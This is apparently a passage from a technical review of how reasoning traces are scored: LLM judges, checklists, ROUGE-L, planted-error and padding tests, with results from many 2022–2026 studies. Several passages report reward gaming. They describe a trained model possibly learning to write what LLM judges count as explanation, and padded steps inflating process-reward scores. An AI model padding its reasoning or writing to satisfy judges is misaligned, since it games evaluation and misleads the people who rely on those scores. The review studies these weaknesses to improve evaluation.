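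The two forms can give the same score, as the triangle problem shows. Emmons and colleagues' prompt includes an example trace that consists only of "√(3² + 4²) = √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5". The prompt gives it 3 out of 4 because the arithmetic is complete but the trace never mentions the Pythagorean theorem. A checklist for the same problem might have four points: the theorem applies, the squares are 9 and 16, their sum is 25, and the root is 5. The trace contains the last three, so it would score 0.75.

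That agreement depends on the list. If the teacher who wrote it had left out the theorem as too obvious, the trace would score 1.0. If the list had only the theorem and the answer, the trace would score 0.5. The author of a checklist decides what is necessary, whereas the 0–4 scale leaves that decision to the judge. The advantage of the checklist is that readers can see the decision and dispute it.

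A model's score can depend more on which reference points are on the list than on the quality of its text. In *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, the reference points include visual evidence, which a model that only writes text can't supply. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 75% of the text points, about as many as GPT-5.4 combined with an image generator. Of all the points, Claude covered 41% and the combination covered 81%.

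In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) use a variant in which the judge also writes the list. They train models to infer the best explanation for a set of observations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. For their Evidence Coverage score, a judge lists every detail in the problem and marks whether the trace connects it to the chosen explanation. Merely restating a detail doesn't count. In one example, three traces from successive stages of training all chose the right answer, but they scored 0, 0.67 and 1 because they connected none, two and all three of the details to it.

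This variant measures the fraction of the problem's details that the trace uses, not whether the trace contains the necessary steps. For the bare triangle calculation, the details might be the right angle and the two legs. The trace uses both legs but never mentions the right angle, so it would score 2/3. An irrelevant detail in the problem, such as the triangle's colour, would lower the score further if the trace didn't use it.

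No researcher has to write a list for each problem, which makes the method easy to apply to new data. But the denominator depends on how the judge divides the text. Suppose a trace explains a patient's fever but omits "headache and vomiting". It scores 1/3 if the judge counts headache and vomiting separately, and 1/2 if it counts them as one detail. In their evaluation prompt, Salimi and colleagues instruct the judge to count them separately.

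Salimi and colleagues also used Evidence Coverage as part of the reward in training. One model's average score then rose from 33% to 53%, compared with 39% after training on correct answers alone. They acknowledge a possible circularity. Although a different model did the final grading, the reward and the final score rely on the same kind of judgment, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what LLM judges count as an explanation.

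### Choices that change what the score measures

Showing the judge the correct answer makes some errors easier to notice. In the physics study, it helped with traces that reached a wrong answer. But it can also lead the judge to grade the answer instead of the reasoning. Romanou and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer but told it to ignore whether the model had reached it. Salimi and colleagues' coverage judge receives only the problem and the trace.

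Reference answers and rubrics don't always make a judge more accurate. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), they improved accuracy on ordinary samples but reduced it on samples that the researchers had manipulated. QwQ-32B's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points on the ordinary samples and fell by 1.2 to 2.2 on the manipulated ones. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that, in question answering, a judge may also disregard a reference answer that conflicts with what it learned in training.

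Another way to focus the grading on the reasoning is to remove the final answer from the trace, as Romanou and colleagues did. This doesn't always hide the answer, because the last step often contains it. It also causes a problem for "answer justification", their criterion for whether the reasoning supports the chosen answer, because the judge no longer has that answer. The judge must either guess the choice from the trace or compare the reasoning with the correct answer, in which case the criterion partly measures accuracy.

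The rating scale and the level of detail in the prompt matter too. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared designs across ten models that rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity and checked answers to questions. On the question-answer pairs, a more detailed prompt lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, though accuracy rarely changed much. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions do make scores more consistent when the wording of the prompt changes.

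Averaging several grades from the same judge reduces random variation but does not remove consistent error. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays, usually three times each. One or two calls were enough for a stable score, but in three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's averaged scores were further from a trained human's scores than a second human's were.

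Very different sets of traces can have the same mean score. Emmons and colleagues divide each 0–4 score by 4 and report the mean, which for coverage was between 95% and 99% for five models. A mean of 95% could arise if one trace in five lacked a step and scored 3, or if one in twenty contained no reasoning and scored 0. The second case is far more worrying for anyone who monitors a model, so the full distribution is worth reporting.

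Checklist scores also depend on how they are combined. If one trace has 1 of 1 required points and another has 1 of 9, the average of their scores is 0.56, but together they contain only 2 of 10 points, or 0.2. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* combines its coverage score with a step-matching score by taking the root mean square, which favours the higher score. A trace with 1 on one score and 0 on the other gets 0.71, compared with 0.5 from a plain average.

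### When separate criteria give nearly the same score

Romanou and colleagues checked whether their judge's criteria measured different things. All five scores correlated with each other at 0.9 or more, and overall quality correlated with each of the others at 0.94 or more, so they analysed only overall quality. At a correlation of 0.9, one score accounts for 81% of the variance in another, so the five scores carry little more information than one.

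Coherence, completeness and clarity may really go together, since all three probably depend on whether the model writing the trace understands the question. The definitions also overlap. Brittlebench's prompt refers to gaps under both coherence and completeness, so a missing step should lower both scores.

The judge's scores may instead all reflect one general impression. Psychologists call this a halo effect and have documented it in human raters for over a century. *Curse of Knowledge* describes the same effect in LLM judges, which gave similar scores on several dimensions even when the text was objectively weaker on some of them.

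Sunkavalli's essay data help separate these explanations. The judges graded Portuguese essays on five skills, and the average correlation between skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. These correlations alone aren't evidence of a halo, because the human scores had an average correlation of 0.64. After Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the part that differences in essay quality and in the judges' strictness could explain, an average correlation of 0.26 remained. When six of the judges graded each skill in a separate call, the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. So in essay grading, much of the correlation was real and some of it came from grading all the skills at once. Trained humans weren't clearly better, since no judge showed a stronger halo than the more affected of two human raters on English essays that both graded.

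Brittlebench's correlations are higher than any of these, which makes a halo more plausible but doesn't prove one, because a few very bad traces can produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose 90 of 100 traces score around 95 on two criteria, with a standard deviation of 3 and no correlation between the criteria, and the other ten score 60 on both. The correlation across all 100 traces is then 0.93. These scores have a mean of 91.5 and a standard deviation of 11. Brittlebench's overall scores are similar, with a mean of about 89 for unaltered questions and a standard deviation of about 11 within a benchmark.

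A better test is to damage one quality and see whether the other scores fall. Emmons and colleagues did this by deleting steps from traces, and coverage fell while legibility often stayed high. Their judge gave both scores in the same call, so a single call can keep two criteria separate, at least when the damage is severe. However, one example in their prompt mixes the two criteria. It contains the same numbers as the bare triangle calculation, hidden in a story about clouds, and gets 2 for coverage instead of 3, partly because it isn't clear that the model is doing mathematics, which is a legibility problem.

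Separate calls are a sensible precaution, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them by default for this reason. An overall score needs its own check because it may reflect things outside the rubric. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites results where criterion scores explained 74% of the variance in one judge's overall verdicts but only 10% in another's. In Brittlebench, each criterion alone explains at least 88%.

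### What a judge can assess that similarity scores can't

A judge can accept a correct paraphrase, such as the one about Tom's apples that got a ROUGE-L of only 0.09. It can also accept a different method, such as counting down to find Mara's change.

A checklist leaves a judge less freedom to credit different methods, because its points come from particular solutions. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* gives the example of calculating the angular momentum of two rotating masses. A student can work mass by mass or use an inertia tensor, and will reach the same answer through different intermediate steps. The paper's benchmark has a second reference solution for 72 of its 283 problems, and each trace gets its highest score across the reference solutions for its problem.

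Researchers can also ask a judge directly about validity, for instance whether each step follows from the previous one, though the judge may answer wrongly. ROUGE-L and semantic coverage do not measure validity directly.

A judge can give reasons as well as a score. Emmons and colleagues' judge commented that Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess. A researcher can check a comment like that against the trace, which is impossible with a bare similarity score.

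### Price, repeatability and the choice of judge

LLM judges use far more computation than the other two methods. Grading a 7,000-token trace on five criteria in separate calls, three times each, means processing 105,000 tokens of trace, plus the instructions. A full training run with Salimi and colleagues' settings would take about 96,000 judge calls (2,400 problems × five passes × four traces per problem × two judge scores per trace).

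Variation between runs is often a smaller problem. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a judge graded ten traces ten times each, and its verdicts on rubric points agreed 98.3% of the time. Much of the remaining variation can come from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In Sunkavalli's study, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated calls, depending on the judge.

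The choice of judge model is a much bigger concern. Sunkavalli's twelve judges differed in average strictness by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, yet their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so they would seem nearly interchangeable from correlation alone. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points, and one judge became unavailable during the study. Unlike a ROUGE-L score, a judge's score may therefore be impossible to reproduce a year later, and an apparent decline in quality may come from a new version of the judge.

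Emmons and colleagues point out that judged coverage also depends on the judge's ability. A more capable judge may fill in a gap without noticing it, or consider a difficult step too obvious to require. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, coverage fell by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points for the three models from other companies and rose by 0.1 for the two Gemini models. These differences are small, but the two judges come from the same family and nearly all the traces scored close to the maximum. Traces with real gaps would be a harder test of whether the judges agree.

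## Tests with deliberately planted errors

Researchers can test a score directly by introducing a known error, called a perturbation, into a sound reasoning trace and checking whether the score falls. Because they planted the error, they know what and where it is, and they don't need experts to agree on it. They can also use the original trace as a control. This matters most for LLM judges, because a judge that finds fault with both versions hasn't detected the planted error.

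### The ROSCOE experiments

Golovneva and colleagues tested scores this way in 2022, when they introduced ROSCOE. They took human-written solutions from six datasets and altered half of the solutions according to fixed rules. Three datasets contain mathematics: MATH (high-school competition problems), AQUA (algebra word problems) and ASDIV (simple word problems with one-line equations). The other three, EntailmentBank, ProofWriter and EQASC, contain chains of facts and deductions in plain English.

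Eight of the twelve rules work on any text. They repeat a step, remove one, swap two, shuffle them all, negate a step, insert a step from an unrelated problem, add a grammar mistake or replace a name. The other four apply only to mathematics. They replace one number, replace one operation, shuffle all the numbers or shuffle all the operations.

The table shows Somers' D on MATH for six of these perturbations, where 1 is perfect. The embedding scores come from all-mpnet-base-v2, an off-the-shelf model.

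| Planted error | ROUGE-L with the problem text | ROUGE-L with a reference | Embedding similarity to the problem text | Semantic coverage of a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number replaced | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.192 | 1.000 |
| One operation replaced | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.999 |
| All operations shuffled | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.135 | 0.992 |
| One step negated | 0.023 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.933 |
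| One step removed | 0.075 | 0.996 | 0.172 | 0.944 |
| All steps shuffled | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.106 | 1.000 |

Without a reference, ROUGE-L is nearly useless for telling clean traces from damaged ones. Leaving ties aside, a D of 0.018 means that the clean trace scored higher in about 51% of pairs and the damaged one in 49%. The problem text usually contains neither the right intermediate result nor the wrong one, so replacing one with the other hardly affects the overlap.

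Off-the-shelf embeddings did only a little better. Golovneva and colleagues got much higher values from an embedding model they had fine-tuned. Its D for similarity to the problem text was 0.777 for negated steps and 0.757 for replaced operations. But they had trained it on errors made by the same rules in other solutions from the same datasets, so the result shows that an embedding model can learn to recognise these kinds of error, not that it recognises bad reasoning in general.

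Even the fine-tuned model reached only 0.216 for removed steps. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that none of their reference-free scores consistently detected a missing step. A trace with a missing step still covers the relevant content, so its similarity to the problem barely changes.

The paper's headline figures don't show such gaps because each is the best result across all perturbations and all the scores in a group. For MATH, one group's figure of 0.939 comes from a score designed to find repetition, on traces with a repeated step. The same score has a D of 0.002 for negated steps.

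### Why ROUGE-L missed every changed operation

The two values of 0.000 in the table are odd, since ROUGE-L detected every replaced number. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that ROUGE detects large changes in wording well and small changes within a step poorly, but this does not fully explain the difference, because replacing one number is also a small change.

Their explanation also conflicts with how Somers' D works, because D counts a tiny drop in the score as much as a large one. Every clean trace in this test had a ROUGE-L of exactly 1.0, so a D of 0.000 means that practically none of the traces with a changed operation scored even slightly lower.

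The tokenizer is a more likely cause, because the standard one removes operators, which makes a trace with a changed operation word for word the same as its reference. The other results fit this explanation. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which count shared words and shared word pairs, also had a D of 0.000 for changed operations, and all three versions had the same result on AQUA and ASDIV. BERTScore, which compares token embeddings, reached 0.999 on the same MATH traces. Golovneva and colleagues say only that they ran the official code for each score, so this explanation is an inference, but unlike theirs, it accounts for the exact zeros.

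If so, a tokenizer that kept the operators would raise the D for changed operations from 0 to nearly 1, but this improvement would be much smaller than it sounds.

### Why the near-perfect results are weak evidence

The clean candidates in the reference-based test were exact copies of the reference, so they all scored 1.0 on both ROUGE-L and semantic coverage. Any trace that scored below 1.0 must therefore have been damaged, and Golovneva and colleagues explain some of the perfect correlations this way. Somers' D then equals the share of damaged traces whose score fell at all. A program that returned 1 for identical texts and 0 for everything else would get a perfect D for every error in the table.

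How well ROUGE-L separates clean traces from faulty ones depends on whether the clean traces are copies of the reference or paraphrases. In the example about Tom's apples, a copy of the reference has a ROUGE-L of 1.0, a copy with the wrong result has 0.92, and a correct paraphrase has 0.09. If the clean traces are copies, ROUGE-L separates them perfectly from the faulty ones, and D is 1. If they are paraphrases like that one, every faulty trace scores higher than every clean one, and D is −1.

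Models rarely reproduce a reference word for word, so a useful score has to rank a correct paraphrase above a near-copy with one fatal error. The ROSCOE experiment didn't test this. A researcher could test it by collecting two independent correct solutions to each problem, using one as the reference and the other as the clean candidate, and planting errors in copies of both.

Semantic coverage was imperfect even on the easy version. With the fine-tuned embedding model, its D for negated steps was 0.741, so about a quarter of the negated traces apparently scored no lower than an exact copy. With the off-the-shelf model, D was 0.933. It isn't clear why the fine-tuned model did worse, but input limits probably don't fully explain it, since its D for single replaced numbers was 0.985.

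Small changes in where errors are planted can also greatly affect a metric's scores. In *RECEVAL*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) made a harder version of the EntailmentBank test by planting errors only in the intermediate conclusions. Many steps in the original dataset copy a fact from the problem, so comparing the trace with the problem text can reveal errors in them. Conclusions that don't appear in the problem text are harder to check this way. ROSCOE's semantic similarity scores reached 0.955 for negated steps and 0.851 for inserted irrelevant ones on the original test, but only 0.40 and 0.34 on the harder version, where ROUGE-2 scored −0.02 and −0.01.

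Scores that test logic did better. ROSCOE's contradiction classifier had a D of 0.82 for negation. Prasad and colleagues' own method splits each step into premises and a conclusion, then uses a similar classifier to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether it contradicts anything earlier. This method had a D of 0.88 for negation and 0.89 for irrelevant steps.

### Can a judge spot one bad step?

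LLM judges should be better at detecting planted errors, because they can check whether a step follows. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini as judges. All three models date from 2025, so the results come from judges well behind the current best.

The traces came from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to MATH problems in which people labelled every step. Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions whose steps were all labelled correct, with a median length of 13 steps. In each one, they picked a step between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a language model rewrite it so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed. For example, "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is true but isn't what the solution needs. They left the other steps unchanged.

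In the first experiment, Mittal and Arike gave the judge the altered step and everything before it, and asked whether the step followed. In the second, they gave it the whole trace and asked for the first bad step, if there was one. They repeated both experiments with the original step instead of the altered one to measure false alarms.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
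| Rejects the altered step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Rejects the original step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Reports an error in the altered trace | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Reports an error in the original trace | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Names exactly the altered step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected the most altered steps, but it also rejected nearly three in ten correct ones. When judging whole traces, GPT-4.1 reported an error in 89.3% of the altered solutions and in more than half of the correct ones. Some of these false alarms may be disagreements about rigour, since a strict reader could object to a skipped derivation that the human labellers accepted. Even so, with this many false alarms, a judge's report that a trace contains an error somewhere is weak evidence that the trace is bad.

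When the judges flagged the wrong step, they tended to flag one before the planted error. Mittal and Arike think the judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. The false alarm rates support this, because a judge that often flags sound steps will sometimes flag one before it reaches the planted error.

A judge is clearly better than ROUGE-L, though, at catching errors that barely change the wording. When the rewrite changed little except an operator, such as "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", o4-mini rejected the step 94.9% of the time. Its lowest rejection rate was 81.1%, for moderately reworded steps, although there were only 37 of those. It also did better on steps with many mathematical symbols, which give a judge something definite to check.

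Newer results on short solutions are better. *ProcessBench* is a benchmark of mathematics solutions with models' own mistakes, in which the first wrong step is marked. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested its judge on 200 of these solutions. The judge identified the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and found no error in 97 of 100 sound ones. The errors differ in kind from those in C²-Faith, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the 3% false alarm rate shows that LLM judges don't always have rates as high as the 40–55% reported there.

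### Missing steps are harder to notice

Mittal and Arike also tested judged coverage, using the 0–4 scale from Emmons and colleagues. They randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle of each trace. The percentages apply only to the middle steps, so even the highest level removes less than 70% of the whole trace. For example, a 13-step trace has eight steps in the middle region, and deleting 70% of them, rounded up, removes six and leaves seven.

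With 70% of the reasoning deleted, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 2.95 out of 4, o4-mini 2.91 and DeepSeek-V3.1 3.29. More than half of each judge's scores were 3 or 4, which should mean that most or all of the necessary reasoning is present. With 10% deleted, the averages were between 3.75 and 3.90, so raising the deletion from 10% to 70% lowered each judge's average by less than one point.

To get reference scores, Mittal and Arike had GPT-4.1 grade the same traces with access to the original versions and a list of the deleted steps. These scores averaged 2.17 at the 70% level. The judges also ranked the traces poorly, with rank correlations to the reference scores of 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. No human checked the reference scores, so the size of the inflation is uncertain. Still, GPT-4.1 used the same rubric both times and gave noticeably higher scores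 when it couldn't see what was missing.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern with a yes-or-no question. Judges of every size tested passed 78–99% of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required calculation. They flagged at most 3.3% of the intact solutions, but a judge that seldom objects to anything would produce the same results. The paper rules this out for only one judge, a model with 26 billion parameters, which flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact but still passed 95.3% of those with a deleted step. The judges were also asked only whether the answer follows, so a judge can reasonably say yes if the missing calculation is easy to work out. This explanation fits the C²-Faith result less well, because its prompt specifically asks whether the reasoning is present.

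In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), telling the judge to look for omissions raised detection by 11 percentage points, but it also raised false alarms on clean traces from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at finding contradictions and invented facts. Researchers can write a prompt for a type of error they already suspect, but it helps little with errors they didn't expect.

### Errors in long traces

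Thirteen steps is short by current standards. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) planted errors in much longer traces. They were auditing CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if an LLM judge also approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by two Qwen3.5 models in "thinking" mode, and made four damaged versions of each with simple text edits. Three judges each assessed every version three times, and the majority decided that judge's verdict. The table shows the share of solutions each judge accepted for three of the four versions.

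| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One intermediate number changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The answer's value changed everywhere | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. In the fourth version, Taşaltı and colleagues deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the answer back at the end, which lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

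The middle number may not have mattered much in some traces, because long traces often calculate the same quantity more than once. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used each number. A judge could reasonably treat an isolated wrong digit as a slip. That doesn't explain the last row of the table. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more traces when the answer's value was changed throughout than when it was changed only at the end, even though the first change damages the trace more. They seem to have mainly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. R1-distill, the judge that CoT-Pass@k normally uses, didn't show this pattern, but it accepted most of the wrong answers in either form.

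The best recent results for long traces come from tests on errors that models made on their own. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people labelled each step. About 40% of the steps are wrong. The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of bad steps that a judge flags and the share of good steps that it leaves unflagged. A judge that flagged half of all steps at random would score 50.

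GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5. Opus flagged 62.5% of the bad steps and, judging from its score, correctly passed about 90% of the good ones. It missed many errors but raised few false alarms, the reverse of the problem in C²-Faith.

The scores were much lower on DeltaBench, which has more than 1,200 long traces on science, coding and general reasoning. Opus got 58.4 there, not far above random flagging. Wang and colleagues raised this to 61.5, about the same as GPT-5.4, by running the open model gpt-oss-120b three times and letting the three copies discuss their findings. On Hard2Verify the same method scored 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single copy. Most of the gain came from pooling their findings, because each copy found errors the others had missed.

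A judge also needs to locate the error in the reasoning, which is harder when the error affects later steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that the bad step may look fine by itself, and the first step that looks wrong may be a later consequence. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 identified the exact step of a planted error in 58.8% and 57.2% of AI agent runs. Their wrong answers were usually later steps, and these were a median of eight steps after the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that six frontier judges were much better at detecting that a run had failed than at finding the step responsible, and that finding it became harder as runs grew longer.

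The judges in C²-Faith erred in the other direction, naming steps that came before the planted error. This may be partly because Mittal and Arike changed one step and left the rest of the solution alone, so the error had no later consequences for a judge to find.

### From planted errors to natural ones

Tests with planted errors measure a score's sensitivity, meaning whether it changes when a particular kind of error is added to a trace. If ROUGE-L gives the same score before and after someone changes a plus to a minus, it can't detect that mistake, even when a model makes it. Passing such a test is harder to interpret than failing it, because models' own errors differ from planted ones in several ways.

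Planted errors differ from natural ones in how often each kind occurs. In ROSCOE's human-rated data, which come from older models, annotators found a missing step in 81 of 200 traces for school mathematics problems and an arithmetic error in only seven. Four of ROSCOE's twelve perturbations alter numbers or operations and one removes a step, so a score could detect most of them and still miss the most common natural error.

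Natural errors may also be harder to detect than planted ones. After a model makes a mistake, it usually continues as if the mistake were true, so the rest of the trace is consistent with it. When a researcher changes a single number, the later steps still use the old one, and the mismatch can reveal the error. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared both kinds of error in a system that answers questions by writing database queries and withholds doubtful answers. The system withheld 70–90% of the answers with planted errors of the kinds that its LLM judge was supposed to catch, but only 43.7% of the model's real wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers, only slightly less than the share of real wrong answers. The paper recommends always reporting results on real errors alongside those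 on planted ones.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, makes its planted-error test fairer with a control. A judge gets credit only if it flags the damaged step and accepts the same step in its original form. By this standard, four judges got credit for at most about a third of the planted conceptual errors.

Researchers can also check whether their planted errors resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this for multiplication by collecting 100 traces in which a model had made a calculation error, then generating 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each. The artificial errors included nearly all of the model's real ones, but training on them still failed to teach models to correct themselves. Multiplication is an unusually easy case because a wrong step is just a wrong number. Researchers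 have no comparable way to list the mistakes a model might make in a proof or a medical diagnosis.

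## Tests that change length or formatting and keep the content

A solution with every necessary step is usually longer than one with gaps, so a score that measures completeness should tend to rise with length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an analysis in which longer answers won LLM-judged comparisons mainly because they contained more information. A correlation between length and score is therefore not enough to show length bias.

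*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a better measure, which is a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge with 90% accuracy on the first kind of pair and 60% on the second would have a length bias of 0.30. But pairs where the shorter answer is better may simply be harder to judge. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to lengthen or shorten one text without changing anything else that matters.

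### Padded and truncated answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges this way. The texts were answers to ordinary questions, though a fifth of the questions in the padding test were mathematical.

For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 base answers averaging 64 words and an expanded version of each averaging 178. The expansions were meant to elaborate without adding facts. Each judge saw both versions and chose the better one or declared a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a judge that ignores length should score about 0.

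For the truncation test, Soumik took 25 complete answers averaging 485 words and cut each at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of its length. In this test the longer answer is better, and the score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose it.

| Judge | Padding, basic prompt | Padding, step-by-step prompt | Padding, combined prompt | Truncation, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
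| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

With the basic prompt, the two Gemini models and Llama preferred the longer answer. GPT-4o and Claude chose the shorter one more often, but only by two and six pairs out of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

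A judge that always chose the longer text would score 1.00 on the truncation test, so high accuracy there is weak evidence by itself that a judge responds to content. In both the truncation and padding tests, the longer text was on average nearly three times as long as the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer text in all 25 truncation pairs but in at most 70% of the padding pairs, so it must have responded to content as well as length.

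These judges also seem much better at noticing missing material than Mittal and Arike's, which gave scores of about 3 out of 4 to traces with most of their middle steps deleted. This is probably because Soumik's judges were given the complete answer, so they didn't have to work out what was missing. A text that stops early is also easier to spot than one with a gap in the middle.

The padding test has two weaknesses. First, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the base answer in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored each pair by actual length, so the result shows a preference for longer text, not strictly for padding. Second, it is hard to lengthen an answer without adding anything useful. In a reasoning trace, a sentence that explains why a step follows may contain no new fact but can still justify the step, so a slight preference for the longer version might be reasonable.

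Soumik also tried to reduce the judges' biases with different prompts. The step-by-step prompt included an instruction to analyse both answers before choosing. For the combined prompt, Soumik added five criteria to this instruction and ran the comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Neither prompt reliably reduced the preference for longer answers, and the combined prompt increased it for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of its criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning, which a longer answer may appear to satisfy better. These criteria can't fully explain the increase, since GPT-4o's preference rose almost as much with the step-by-step prompt, which had none.

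However, the combined prompt raised some judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences. Claude's agreement rose from 58% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 63.5% to 71%. Better agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge has become less sensitive to length.

### Lengthened solutions to maths problems

Tests on mathematical reasoning have mostly used reward models, which developers train to give a text a number instead of prompting them to grade it. Some score a whole solution, and others, called process reward models, score each step. Their results don't transfer directly to prompted judges, but they do show how a language model's assessment of a solution can change with its length.

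*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution, an incorrect one and a wordier version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the wordier ones 477. A reward model unaffected by length should score the wordier version above the incorrect solution as often as it does the original correct one.

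All five models had a significant gap. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa language model, favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Results for process reward models are mixed. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened individual steps by duplicating text or having a language model reword them, and the longer steps consistently got higher scores. But *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording solutions or changing their verbosity usually moved the scores of two process reward models by less than 0.1.

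In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) padded thousands of maths solutions with extra steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones. Scores from one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, rose by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. Scores from another, RLHFlow-PRM, rose that much for only 1.9%, but their correlation with correctness was just 0.10 to begin with, so their stability is not a reason to prefer that model.

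Some of this effect is simple arithmetic. If the score of a trace is the average of its step scores, adding m steps to a trace of k steps changes it by:

m / (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Suppose a trace has four steps with an average score of 0.6, and a model adds two steps that restate the question and score 0.9 each. The average rises to 0.7 with no new reasoning. Restating the question is an easy way to add steps that contain no errors. If the trace's score is instead its lowest step score, an extra step can't raise it unless it changes the scores of later steps.

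Shihab and colleagues also tested a prompted judge, the small model Llama 3 8B. When they added the redundant steps, the correlation between its scores and correctness fell by only 0.01, from 0.34, compared with a fall of 0.13, from 0.38, for the process reward model Math-Shepherd. This is mildly encouraging for prompted judges, but it doesn't rule out a preference for padding, because the correlation wouldn't change if the judge raised every padded solution's score by the same amount.

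### ROUGE-L and answer length

Padding affects ROUGE-L more predictably. Added words that match nothing in the reference always lower the score, and the length ceiling limits the score of a text much longer than its reference.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much this can distort research on short question answering. Researchers build detectors that predict which of a model's answers are false. To test a detector, they need to know which answers are actually false, and many have used ROUGE-L to decide, counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L with the reference answer is at least 0.3.

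The paper gives the example question "When was Pride and Prejudice written?", with the reference answer "1813". A model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reply has 12 words and one matches the reference, so ROUGE-L is 2/13, or 0.15, and the answer counts as false. Any answer of six or more words would fail against this reference. In another example, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model's answer is "23 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

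On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, Mistral 7B answered 7.8% of questions correctly by the ROUGE-L rule and 39.0% according to an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini. When the prompt included five examples with very short answers, the ROUGE-L figure rose to 20.9% and the judge's figure fell slightly, to 35.8%. The examples had mainly made the model's answers shorter, but a researcher using only ROUGE-L would have concluded that they made the model far more accurate.

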